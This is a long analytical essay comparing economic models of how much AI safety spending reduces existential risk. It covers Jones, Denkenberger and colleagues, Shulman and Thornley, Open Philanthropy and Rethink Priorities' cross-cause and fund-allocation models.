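Jones kept the conclusion about 1% of GDP when he published the paper as a chapter of the NBER book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, but in talks he has often defended a smaller number. He ended his August 2025 slides by calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, and asking which mitigation strategies would be effective. In January 2026, he told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the article gives at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, return to $100 billion. With consistent units, each of the first dollars of such a budget returns about $2 if the risk is 5% and about 40 cents if it is 1%.

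Jones has also become more worried. In a Stanford podcast from June 2026, introduced by McDowell (2026), he explains why with the idea of weak links. Producing something valuable takes many steps, and a failure at any one of them can ruin the result. AI will enrich the economy slowly because machines must first take over nearly every step. Harm can come much faster, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the electricity grid or the financial system. Later that month, he went on leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic, according to an author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article on AI and the economy. The company had approached him after he finished the article.

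The weak-link argument fits poorly with the exponential curve. If an attacker can choose which link to break, protecting 17 of 20 links may reduce the danger very little, and most of the benefit comes from protecting the last few. Jones does not apply this argument to his spending model. If he did, early safety spending would achieve much less than the exponential curve implies, and the success curve would look more like a threshold.

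## Philanthropic and government estimates that assume the risk reduction

Jones guessed the parameters of his curve, but readers can still use it to calculate how much the second trillion dollars would reduce risk. Many shorter calculations instead assume that a given sum of money or number of researchers would reduce risk by a particular amount. That amount is usually a judgement, and it largely determines the result.

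### The price of one more researcher

In January 2017, a group of volunteers in Oxford started the Oxford Prioritisation Project to give away £10,000 as effectively as possible. They built quantitative models of four charities, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does technical research on AI risk. Sittler and Jacob L, who ran the project, call these models "extremely speculative" in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* and say the team built them in the project's last few weeks. The two chose the four charities themselves, partly on hunches about impact and partly on how instructive each would be to model. The money went to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

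The project's page about the MIRI model did not open in December 2026, but *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's structure and reuses it with some inputs changed. The model multiplies the value of the future by the chance that AI causes extinction and by the share of that risk one more researcher removes, then divides by the cost of a researcher. None of these inputs concerns the quality of MIRI's research, so the same calculation would fit any organisation that hired safety researchers at the same cost.

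The step from researchers to risk comes from the Global Priorities Project's calculator, in which users enter the effect of doubling the field. The 2022 version has these inputs:

| Input | Average | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field when risky AI arrives | 500 | 90–1,000 |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling all safety work | 3% | 0.1–10% |
| Researchers eventually added for each one hired now | 2.3 | 0.75–5 |
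| Cost of a researcher's whole career | $6 million | $3–10 million |

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the risk from AI in two ways, which together average about 5.4% over the next century. The averages can be used for a rough calculation of how much risk each billion dollars averts. Doubling a field of 500 researchers costs $3 billion and averts 3% of the 5.4% risk, which is about 16 basis points, or 5.4 per billion dollars. With logarithmic returns, the first researcher added achieves 1.44 times the average of the 500 added, which raises the figure to 7.8 basis points per billion. Multiplying by 2.3 for the colleagues each recruit eventually brings in raises it to about 18.

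Denkenberger et al. concede that the last step is generous, because someone also has to pay those colleagues. Their own simulation gives a 90% range of 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion.

The result depends most on the 3%, which the paper assigns without citing evidence. Four other inputs are marked as higher than in the original model, but the 3% is not, so it probably comes from the Oxford project. It is the mean of a very skewed distribution whose median is 1%. Using the median instead would lower the estimate from 18 basis points per billion to 6.

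If $3 billion has turned out not to be enough and each further doubling of the required spending is equally likely, a 3% chance that one more doubling is enough implies a range of 33 doublings. The hardest cases would then cost about ten billion times as much as the existing field, which is a strange thing to believe. A more natural explanation is that money cannot prevent most failures. If the upper limit is $10,000 billion, as in Cotton-Barratt's example, doubling the field would avert about 8.5% of the failures that money can prevent. An overall figure of 3% then means that about 65% of failures have no solution at any price. Denkenberger and colleagues don't say whether they believe this, and they can use their model without deciding.

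### Resilient foods or AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether AI safety is a better use of money than resilient foods, such as mushrooms, which people could still produce if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked the sun. The paper has two versions of the food model. One uses a survey of 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. The other version uses the estimates of one author, Anders Sandberg.

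| Money for resilient foods | Value relative to AI safety, survey version | Value relative to AI safety, Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times | 100 times |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times | 10 times |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 4 times |

The probability that foods are the better choice ranges from 84% for the 100 millionth dollar in the survey version to 99% for the next dollar in Sandberg's version.

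This model assumes logarithmic returns for both causes, but the assumption matters much more for resilient foods. The world had spent less than $1 million on them, so the next dollar falls on the steep early part of the curve. If returns to foods were constant, the next dollar would be worth only as much as the average one, and the ratios of 400 and 100 would fall to 20 and 10. For AI safety, the logarithmic assumption raises the estimate by a factor of only 1.44, so constant returns would make it look about 30% less cost-effective.

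The ranking depends far more on the assumed total spending on AI safety. All the ratios compare foods with the next dollar after the first $3 billion of AI safety spending, although the field received only about $10 million a year according to the paper. Using the expected total of $3 billion is reasonable for work with a deadline, as earlier sections explained. But if AI safety received only $100 million in total, logarithmic returns would make its next dollar 30 times as valuable, and that dollar would be worth at least five times as much as the 100 millionth dollar for foods. If it received $30 billion, every ratio in the table would be ten times larger.

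Denkenberger and colleagues describe their result as robust because they had to make three inputs pessimistic in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, before AI safety looked more cost-effective. All of these inputs concern foods and nuclear war, and the test covers only the next dollar spent. They left the AI inputs unchanged, reasoning that the Oxford project had already considered their uncertainty.

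For the 100 millionth dollar, raising the AI risk from 5.4% to 10% and the effect of a doubling from 3% to 10% makes AI safety about six times as valuable. This eliminates the advantage of foods in the survey version and reverses it in Sandberg's. Neither change is extreme, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century, and 10% per doubling is the top of the paper's own range.

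The same team, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, compared AI safety with preparing for a global loss of electricity and industry in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They are less confident about this comparison, giving a 50–88% probability that a preparation programme of about $40 million would be more cost-effective than AI safety. They also conclude that AI safety is the more important cause and should receive more money in total. Only a model with diminishing returns can show that a small, neglected cause deserves the next dollar while a large one deserves most of the budget.

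### A government package that is mostly about pandemics

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether preventing catastrophes passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety or pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a ten-year package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters:

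| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

This adds up to $319.6 billion, and they allow $400 billion. AI accounts for about 3% of the itemised cost but more than half of the risk in the estimates they take from Ord.

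They assume the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, which is still more than the package costs.

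The 0.1 percentage point reduction is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything known about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their own best estimate is 5 in 1,000. They put the risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would remove about a twentieth of that risk on the lower figure and more than a quarter on the higher one.

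For the whole package, 0.1 percentage points works out to 0.025 basis points per billion dollars, and their best estimate to 0.125. Neither is an estimate for AI safety. To get one, the reader has to divide the effect among the parts of the package:

- If every dollar is equally effective, AI work scores 0.025.
- If AI work delivers a share of the benefit that matches AI's share of the risk, it scores about 0.56.
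- If AI work delivers the entire benefit, it scores 1.

These scores differ by a factor of 40, and the analysis gives no reason to prefer any of them. It also has no parameter for the difficulty of alignment, so the assumed effect is equally compatible with a problem that would take $1 billion to solve and one that would take $9 billion.

Deciding whether to fund the AI part of the package may not require knowing how hard alignment is. By Shulman and Thornley's conservative method, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans. The whole package therefore breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.062 percentage points, not far below the 0.1 they assume. But the $10 billion for AI safety would break even with only a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or about 0.015 basis points per billion dollars. The bottom of Denkenberger and colleagues' range is more than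 ten times higher. Of the models discussed so far that produce a comparable figure, only Jones's would fall short, with about 0.001 in its baseline. A government could therefore approve the $10 billion if it rejected a view as pessimistic as Jones's.

### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety, but it has published little about how much risk its grants remove. On its page about a $500,000 grant to MIRI, it explains the decision qualitatively. It made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research", in light of other considerations. The Oxford project took nearly the opposite approach, giving a numerical estimate for MIRI without assessing its research.

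In the *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, described a plan to divide its money into "buckets of capital" with different assumptions, rather than rank all its causes on one scale. One bucket would value every grant by its effect on the long-run future. A funder organised like this can decide how much to put into a bucket without knowing how many basis points of risk a billion dollars would remove.

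The best-known estimate is $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point, which Sempere reads as Open Philanthropy's valuation of the world. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast as an estimate of what the foundation's "last dollar" could achieve. A foundation that funds its best opportunities first will spend its last dollar on the least effective grant it makes. It should fund any proposal that is more cost-effective than that grant, so the grant's cost per basis point is also the most the foundation should pay for one.

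Cotra based the $20 billion figure on research to speed up the response to new pathogens, an area that could plausibly absorb a great deal of money. Cotra wanted to find out whether the foundation could spend its whole budget usefully on the long-term future, and regarded the estimate as conservative. Cotra also thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. The figure converts to 0.05 basis points per billion dollars, but this is a cautious estimate of the return on pandemic preparedness, not on alignment research.

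The lower bound of $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction is easy to beat, since a $500,000 grant would need only a 1 in 400 million chance of saving the world to meet it. It is less impressive if only people alive today count. A basis point would then save 800,000 expected lives at a cost of $25,000 each, several times what the best global health charities spend to save a life.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a newer figure, or an equivalent one for AI safety. Such an estimate would now have to account for the possibility that each generation of AI could help align the next, which Cotra discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. If that works, a funder could spend very large sums on computing power for safety research, and the last dollar might achieve much more than it could when people had to do all the work.

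### Averages and margins

Shulman and Thornley estimate the effect of a large programme, while the last dollar is a marginal figure. If a programme raises total effort from E₀ to E₁, its average effect is:

(F(E₁) − F(E₀)) ÷ (E₁ − E₀)

A donor who adds a little more afterwards gets a return equal to the slope at the end, F′(E₁). This slope is guaranteed to equal the average return only if F is a straight line, so anyone who uses the average to value the next grant is assuming constant returns. The table shows how large the error can be for an invented programme that raises safety spending from $1 billion to $11 billion and removes 100 basis points of risk. All figures in the table are in basis points.

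| How returns behave | First billion of the programme | Average billion | Next billion after the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | 29 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Each billion achieves 20% more than the one before | 3.9 | 10 | 24 |
| A threshold halfway through | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A government can use an average to decide whether to accept or reject the whole programme, but not to decide how large the programme should be. Shulman and Thornley recognise this when they say that the best parts of their package must have better benefit-cost ratios than the whole. The same is probably true within the AI part. They mention $20 million of AI safety grants from the National Science Foundation, and a $10 billion programme would be 500 times larger.

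*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a forum post with a spreadsheet, divides an assumed 10% chance that the research community averts a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000, so an additional researcher adds less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming a fixed percentage reduction in risk, perhaps 5–10%, each time the number of researchers doubles, and thought the results might be only a little smaller.

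The author instead added a correction in which each extra researcher achieves slightly less than the one before. Users set the rate of decline by estimating how much of its effect the community would lose at half its size. If half the community would achieve 70% of the full effect, the next researcher achieves 38% as much as the average researcher.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down such a function. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organisation might succeed, so returns could increase over some range. This criticism of the correction is fair, but it applies equally to the original division, which also assumes a function.

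Assuming constant returns gives absurd results when the assumed effect is large. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought that work on slowing down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point of risk reduction, or $1 billion per 10 percentage points. That rate might hold for a few well-placed grants, but if it stayed constant, $10 billion would remove 100 percentage points of risk, which is possible only if catastrophe is otherwise certain.

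### What an assumed number is good for

Sittler and Jacob L wanted to make an actual grant because they thought effective altruists too often listed considerations without weighing them. People have to weigh considerations to put a number on them, and readers can then see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks that doubling the field would avert 10% of bad outcomes can enter that figure in Denkenberger and colleagues' model and get a new answer in a minute. This is harder with Cook and Corlouer's model, which has 40 inputs.

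Assumed numbers are most convincing as bounds. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* is another career calculator. Its author found a figure of unknown origin in the post, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as a demonstration of what follows from a set of assumptions sceptical about AI. That can still be useful, because if AI safety looks worthwhile even on assumptions that are too pessimistic, the exact values don't matter. They do matter when ranking two causes, because an error in either estimate can reverse the order.

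The main objection to these models is that their results depend directly on an effect the modeller assumes. Multiplying the assumed effect by ten multiplies the result by ten. Cotton-Barratt also has to guess his bounds, but his result changes fairly little even if the upper bound is badly wrong. Simulation does not remove the dependence on the assumed effect. Denkenberger and colleagues ran up to 32,000 samples, and the top of their range for AI safety is about 500 times the bottom. The range they chose for the effect of a doubling already spans a factor of 100.

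Their log-normal distribution for that effect also excludes negative values, so safety work cannot increase the risk in their model. They consider harm unlikely, and argue that it is no more likely for AI safety than for resilient foods. A commenter on the *Expected ethical value* post was less sure, and quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy on the possibility that concern about AI risk had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. Berger did not claim that this was true, only that effective altruists had given it little attention. The possibility of harm is a particular problem for arguments that rely on a lower bound for the effect, because they fail if the true effect could be below zero. If a programme has a 25% chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, its expected effect is half the assumed figure, and at 50% it is zero.

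## Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released an online tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its risk model allows for safety spending to backfire and raise the risk it was meant to lower, a possibility that Denkenberger and colleagues had excluded. The tool has no variable for the required effort, although Michael Dickens, who helped to build it, had included a distribution for that effort in his own 2021 model.

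### From a project to years of life

Users describe a project with probability distributions, and the tool runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 samples. Each sample goes through these steps:

1. Draw whether the project has any effect on risk.
2. If it does, draw whether the effect is good or bad.
3. Draw the size of the effect, as a proportional change in the yearly risk. The change lasts a few decades at most.
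4. Simulate whether a catastrophe happens with and without the project, and count the difference in years of human life up to a cut-off date.
5. Divide by the cost.

The result is in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. By default, the tool stops counting in the year 3023 and assumes that people stay on Earth. Users can set the end date thousands of years later, in which case the tool assumes that humanity spreads through the galaxy at a constant speed. They also enter a yearly extinction risk for each of several future eras.

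On average, a project removes this share of the yearly risk:

q × s × (g − (1 − g) × h)

Here q is the chance of any effect, g is the chance that an effect is good, s is the size of a good effect, and h is the size of a bad effect relative to a good one.

### The default AI project

The tool comes with ready-made projects, including an "AI Misalignment Megaproject" that costs at least $8 billion. By default, this project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. The project therefore has a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it.

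If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected effect is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 1.1% of the effect size. The default makes a bad effect only 30% as large as a good one, which raises the figure to 1.6%. The table varies the backfire share and holds the chance of any effect at 2.7%.

| Share of effects that are bad | Expected effect if harm is as large as benefit | Expected effect if harm is 30% as large |
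|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% of the effect size | 2.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.9% |
| 70% | −1.1% | 0.2% |
| 80% | −1.6% | −0.1% |

The model's result is proportional to the chance that the project has any effect. Raising that chance from 2.7% to 27% makes the expected benefit or harm ten times larger. Whether the project is beneficial or harmful on balance depends only on the backfire share and the size of the harms relative to the benefits. By default, the harms are smaller than the benefits, and the project breaks even at a backfire share of 77%.

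An invented example shows the conversion to life-years. Suppose AI brings a 0.2% extinction risk every year for 25 years, about 5% in total, and a $10 billion project would remove a tenth of that risk if it worked. If success were certain, the project would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.5 percentage points. With the default probabilities, the expected reduction is 0.008 percentage points. If survival means that 8 billion people live on Earth for another 1,000 years, the project gains about 660 million life-years, or 66 life-years per $1,000. Counting only the next 150 years lowers this to 10 life-years per $1,000.

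One user who ran the megaproject with its default settings got an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000, about seven times the tool's benchmark for GiveWell. If all of that came from preventing extinction, and humanity then survived until 3023 at today's population, a loose conversion gives a reduction in extinction risk of roughly 0.2 basis points per billion dollars. More than 99.6% of the samples showed no effect, so the whole average came from a few hundred samples.

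### What stands in for difficulty

If the user in the example above changes the cost from $10 billion to $20 billion and leaves the other inputs alone, the score halves from 66 to 33, because the tool uses cost only as a divisor. In a model with a success curve, doubling the budget would also raise the chance of success. Here the user has to work out the new chance separately and type it in.

The model's inputs reflect the difficulty of alignment implicitly, mostly through the 2.7% figure. A commenter on the forum post that introduced the tool thought a project costing more than $8 billion should do better than that. A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money wouldn't be needed. They added that even if the difficulty lay in between, the politics of getting people to adopt a solution seemed "extremely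 daunting".

This describes a distribution of difficulty, which Cotton-Barratt's formula can quantify. Suppose total effort would otherwise reach $10 billion, the megaproject adds another $10 billion, and the required effort is between $1 billion and $10 trillion, equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. The extra money then has a 7.5% chance of making the difference. Matching the tool's 1.9% chance of a good effect would require assuming that developers adopt only about a quarter of the solutions. The tool's estimate is even more pessimistic than this comparison suggests, because a success in the tool removes only part of the risk for a few decades, while crossing Cotton-Barratt's threshold solves the problem permanently.

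The 2.7% could equally come from someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless or from someone who thinks it is nearly solved. They would disagree about how much risk remains, but the tool takes that number as a separate input and doesn't check that the two are consistent.

The model also doesn't check projects against each other. A commenter noticed that the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small-scale AI project, and had expected the larger project to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The team agreed with the reasoning. The defaults might still be defensible, because the small project aims for a far smaller effect, reducing risk by between 0.0001% and 0.0055%. But deriving both projects from one success curve would have avoided the question of whether their chances of success are consistent.

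The size of the effect may also represent some of the difficulty. Another commenter argued that no project has an effect of exactly zero, and showed how to set the chance of no effect to zero while keeping the same expected value. For the megaproject, this would mean an effect that always happens but is 37 times smaller. The average is therefore the same whether money rarely helps or always helps a little.

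### Why 150,000 samples are too few

Over long time horizons, the model's average result for existential risk projects swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of samples.

To explain the problem, a commenter roughly guessed that a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A run of 150,000 samples would then contain one or two in which the project prevents extinction, and about a fifth of runs would contain none. The model multiplies each of these rare samples by the value of the entire future, which varies enormously. A 1% difference in the rate of expansion makes a huge difference over 50,000 years. The most extreme sample therefore tends to determine whether the average is positive or negative. The team expected that if a quarter of effects are bad, about a quarter of runs would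 come out negative.

The same commenter suggested simulating only the value of survival and calculating the change in extinction risk directly. This works because the tool draws the two independently, so the project's expected value is close to the product of their averages. The value of survival is positive in this model, and the megaproject's expected effect on risk is also positive under the default inputs, so its expected value must be positive however much the simulation's results vary. Dickens wrote code for a more direct calculation in his spare time after the launch, but rebuilding the tool around it would have taken a long time.

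The instability still shows how uneven the outcomes of individual projects are in the model. Almost every project accomplishes nothing, and very few samples account for nearly all the expected benefit or harm.

### Difficulty and the size of the future

According to Rethink Priorities, the value of reducing existential risk depends most on how long humanity lasts and how fast it expands into space. Arvo Muñoz Morán's companion report examines this by combining different paths for future risk with different paths for growth. In the widest gap, presented by Clatterbuck (2024), a philosopher on the team, in the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, the future is worth 110 million times more if risk falls sharply after the present period and value grows with the volume of space people settle than if both risk and yearly value stay constant.

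No plausible disagreement about alignment changes the result as much as assumptions about the future do. Even replacing the 2.7% with certainty would only multiply the result by 37. The difficulty of alignment therefore matters less than those assumptions for someone who is choosing between AI safety and malaria nets and is willing to count people tens of thousands of years from now.

However, the size of the future is the same for any two AI safety projects, so it cancels out when a donor compares them. The comparison then depends on each project's cost, its chance of having an effect, the size of that effect and the chance of backfire. If a project is expected to increase risk, a larger future makes its expected value worse.

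Difficulty may also affect how long the benefit lasts. The tool assumes that safety work has no permanent effect on risk, and a commenter objected that building an aligned superintelligence might protect humanity for a very long time. The team suggested entering a very low risk after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to an eventual discovery. This works for people who expect the discovery anyway, but much less well for those who doubt it, because it assumes the later safety. Clatterbuck reports that persistence strongly affected the results of Muñoz Morán's model, where a measure that lowers risk for 100 years was worth far more than one that Congress overturns after five.

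### When AI safety beats malaria nets tenfold

Laura Duffy, also at Rethink Priorities, limited the comparison to the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that population and quality of life stay about the same as today. She compared twelve hypothetical existential risk projects, each costing $100 million, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. This table shows six of the projects.

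| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Value relative to bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 0.7 times |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 10 times |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 44 times |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 42 times |
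| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 3,500 times |

Duffy considers project 11 implausible. In the talk, Clatterbuck said that even under the most favourable assumptions, existential risk work was only two orders of magnitude better than bed nets, but for this project the gap is three and a half orders of magnitude.

Duffy's main result is that a project is at least ten times as cost-effective as bed nets if it reduces extinction risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. A reduction of one basis point, for 8 billion people over 150 years, is worth 120 million life-years, or 120 life-years per $1,000 if it costs $1 billion. Bed nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000 in Duffy's model, so a project must avert 191 per $1,000 to be ten times as cost-effective, which requires a reduction of 1.6 basis points per billion dollars.

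Clatterbuck says that existential risk researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars. The threshold is inside that range. The models in earlier sections fall on both sides of the threshold, with Denkenberger and colleagues' average inputs giving about 18 basis points per billion dollars and Jones's baseline giving about 0.001. Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment can therefore determine the ranking over this horizon.

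Duffy enters the basis points directly and assumes constant returns, so the threshold can be used to check an estimate but doesn't help produce one. It also applies only to the comparison with malaria. With Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much chickens can suffer, campaigns against cages beat every project in the table except 11.

### Risk aversion and backfire

Projects 7 and 9 have nearly the same expected value, but Project 7 will probably do some good, while Project 9 will probably do nothing and has a 45% chance of doing harm if it has any effect. Duffy tested how the two compare for risk-averse donors.

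Some donors mainly want to avoid wasting their money or making things worse. Even a slight aversion to these outcomes gives a negative score to project 9 and every other project with a 45% backfire share. Project 7's score stays positive under a small to moderate aversion. Other donors care about the change in the probability of catastrophe but give extra weight to the chance that a project leaves it unchanged or raises it. At the stronger of the two weightings Duffy tested, project 7 still beats bed nets, but project 9 does not.

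Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, such as extinction, value existential risk work more highly than risk-neutral donors would. This preference didn't overturn Duffy's main comparisons. A high chance of backfire can still count against a project for these donors, because it makes the worst outcome more likely.

Duffy's inputs guarantee that every project has a positive expected value, because harm is never more likely than benefit and never larger. Only risk aversion can make a score negative. The online tool does not guarantee a positive expected value. Under its default inputs, its estimates for the AI megaproject range from −56 to 154 DALYs per $1,000 across the alternative weightings for risk-averse donors.

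Rethink Priorities' model includes a separate draw for backfire, since a project that might lower AI risk might also raise it. The draw is crude because the harm follows a scaled version of the benefit's distribution. The team accepted that separate distributions for harm and benefit would be more realistic but wanted to limit the number of settings. Cotton-Barratt's and Dickens's models cannot represent harmful safety work because their success curves can never slope downwards.

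The 30% figure also covers very different kinds of work. Clatterbuck speculates that governance and evaluations of AI systems carry little risk of backfire, that a pause carries somewhat more because it might let malicious developers get ahead, and that building new agentic capabilities carries the most. A funder could reasonably enter 5% for governance and evaluations and 50% for new agentic capabilities.

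### Arbitrary bounds and missing correlations

Rethink Priorities wanted to base the model's defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not get agreement on them. It then advised users to put "very little trust" in the defaults. A critic warned that many people would use them anyway. Rethink Priorities has since built another model, which it uses to evaluate funds instead of individual projects.

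The team also warns that probability distributions can create false confidence, because a user who knows nothing about an input still has to choose where its range ends. A poorly chosen upper bound has little effect in Cotton-Barratt's model, but poorly chosen bounds on the value of the future can cause much larger errors. If that value is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000, its average is 145. Raising the upper bound to 10,000 raises the average to 1,086, so a tenfold increase in an arbitrary bound makes the project look 7.5 times as valuable.

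The tool also draws every input independently, so it leaves out any links between them. The team warns that a link between backfire and the speed of space colonisation, for example, could make the expected value "massively negative". If good and bad effects are equally large and 30% of effects are bad, the expected value becomes negative once the future is more than 2.3 times as valuable in the cases where the project backfires as in those where it helps. With the tool's default settings, which assume smaller harms, the future would have to be about 8 times as valuable. The difficulty of alignment could create such a link, because very capable AI might make alignment harder and safety work more likely to backfire, while also making it easier to settle other star systems.

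A link between the amount of risk and the chance of reducing it seems even more likely, because both depend on how hard alignment is. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. If alignment is fairly easy, the risk from AI is 2% and a project has a 5% chance of having an effect. If it is hard, the risk is 20% and the chance is 0.4%. The average risk is 11% and the average chance is 2.7%, the tool's default. If the two values are drawn independently, their expected product is the product of these averages, 0.30%. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 0.09%. The tool would overstate the project's value by a factor of more than three, because it would combine the high risk of the hard case with the higher chance of having an effect in the easy one.

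## Rethink Priorities' 2026 fund-allocation model

The 2023 tool scores projects one at a time and leaves users to divide their budget. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a model that divides the budget for them. It guides the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and distributes them among eight existing funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It also powers the Donor Compass, a quiz that recommends how to divide donations based on the user's beliefs.

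Only one of the eight entries is an AI safety fund, which is run by Longview Philanthropy. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations for work ranging from technical research to advocacy. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview but makes its own estimates of the fund's effects.

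### From simulations to a score

For each fund, Rethink Priorities runs thousands to millions of simulations, which produce a distribution of possible effects per $1 million. A "worldview", meaning a set of moral beliefs and an attitude to risk, then turns this distribution into a single number. The worldview's risk profile determines how to average the simulated outcomes, and the score for each kind of effect is:

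score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (effect in the period × weight on the period)

The model divides the future into six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies the formula to data from March 31, 2026. GiveWell's fund scores 20,024 under a worldview that counts only humans and weights the period after 500 years at 0.10. Almost all of that score comes from the first five years.

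Funds that work on extinction risk get nearly all their score from the last period. In the launch discussion, Laura Duffy explained that the model assumes a "Time of Perils", in which risk is unusually high now and falls if humanity survives. A fund changes the chance of surviving the dangerous period, perhaps only temporarily, and the model multiplies that change by the life-years that would follow. Duffy called this structure a weakness because risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly.

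### The AI fund's inputs

The AI fund's effect depends on AI's share of total extinction risk, how much of that share a dollar removes, the chance of doing harm, and the size of the future. Rethink Priorities says it is uncertain how the risk divides among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and how much risk the funds can remove. Its methodology gives no figures for the AI fund and refers readers to a spreadsheet. As in the 2023 tool, no input represents how much effort alignment requires, so a modeller who decides that alignment is harder has to adjust AI's share of the risk and the effect of a dollar separately.

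The published scores don't reveal the assumed reduction per dollar either. These are the March 2026 results for the worldview described above:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy (Longview) | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI (Longview) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
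| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Without the 0.10 weight, the AI fund's risk-neutral score is about 1.1 × 10³¹ life-years per $1 million. The same score results from 1 basis point per billion dollars and a future of 1.1 × 10³⁸ life-years, or from 100 basis points and a future of 1.1 × 10³⁶ life-years.

As in the 2023 tool, the difficulty of alignment matters little in a comparison with global health if the donor is risk-neutral and counts the far future. The AI fund would still score far above GiveWell if its assumed effect were divided by a trillion. But in May 2026, the Cross-Cause Fund used 14 worldviews, including five, with a combined weight of 30%, that counted nothing beyond 100 years. Under those five worldviews, if extinction would otherwise come soon and 8 billion people would live through that century, a fund has to remove about 0.25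 basis points of extinction risk per billion dollars to match GiveWell's score. The estimates in earlier sections fall both above and below that figure.

Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page warned in June 2026 that the split among catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest, because it depends on guesses about how the risks compare. In May, Duffy had promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which Rethink Priorities was still preparing in November, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

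### Discounting the best outcomes

The second column of scores uses a risk profile for donors who distrust very optimistic scenarios. It ranks the simulated outcomes from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, an outcome at percentile p gets the weight:

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

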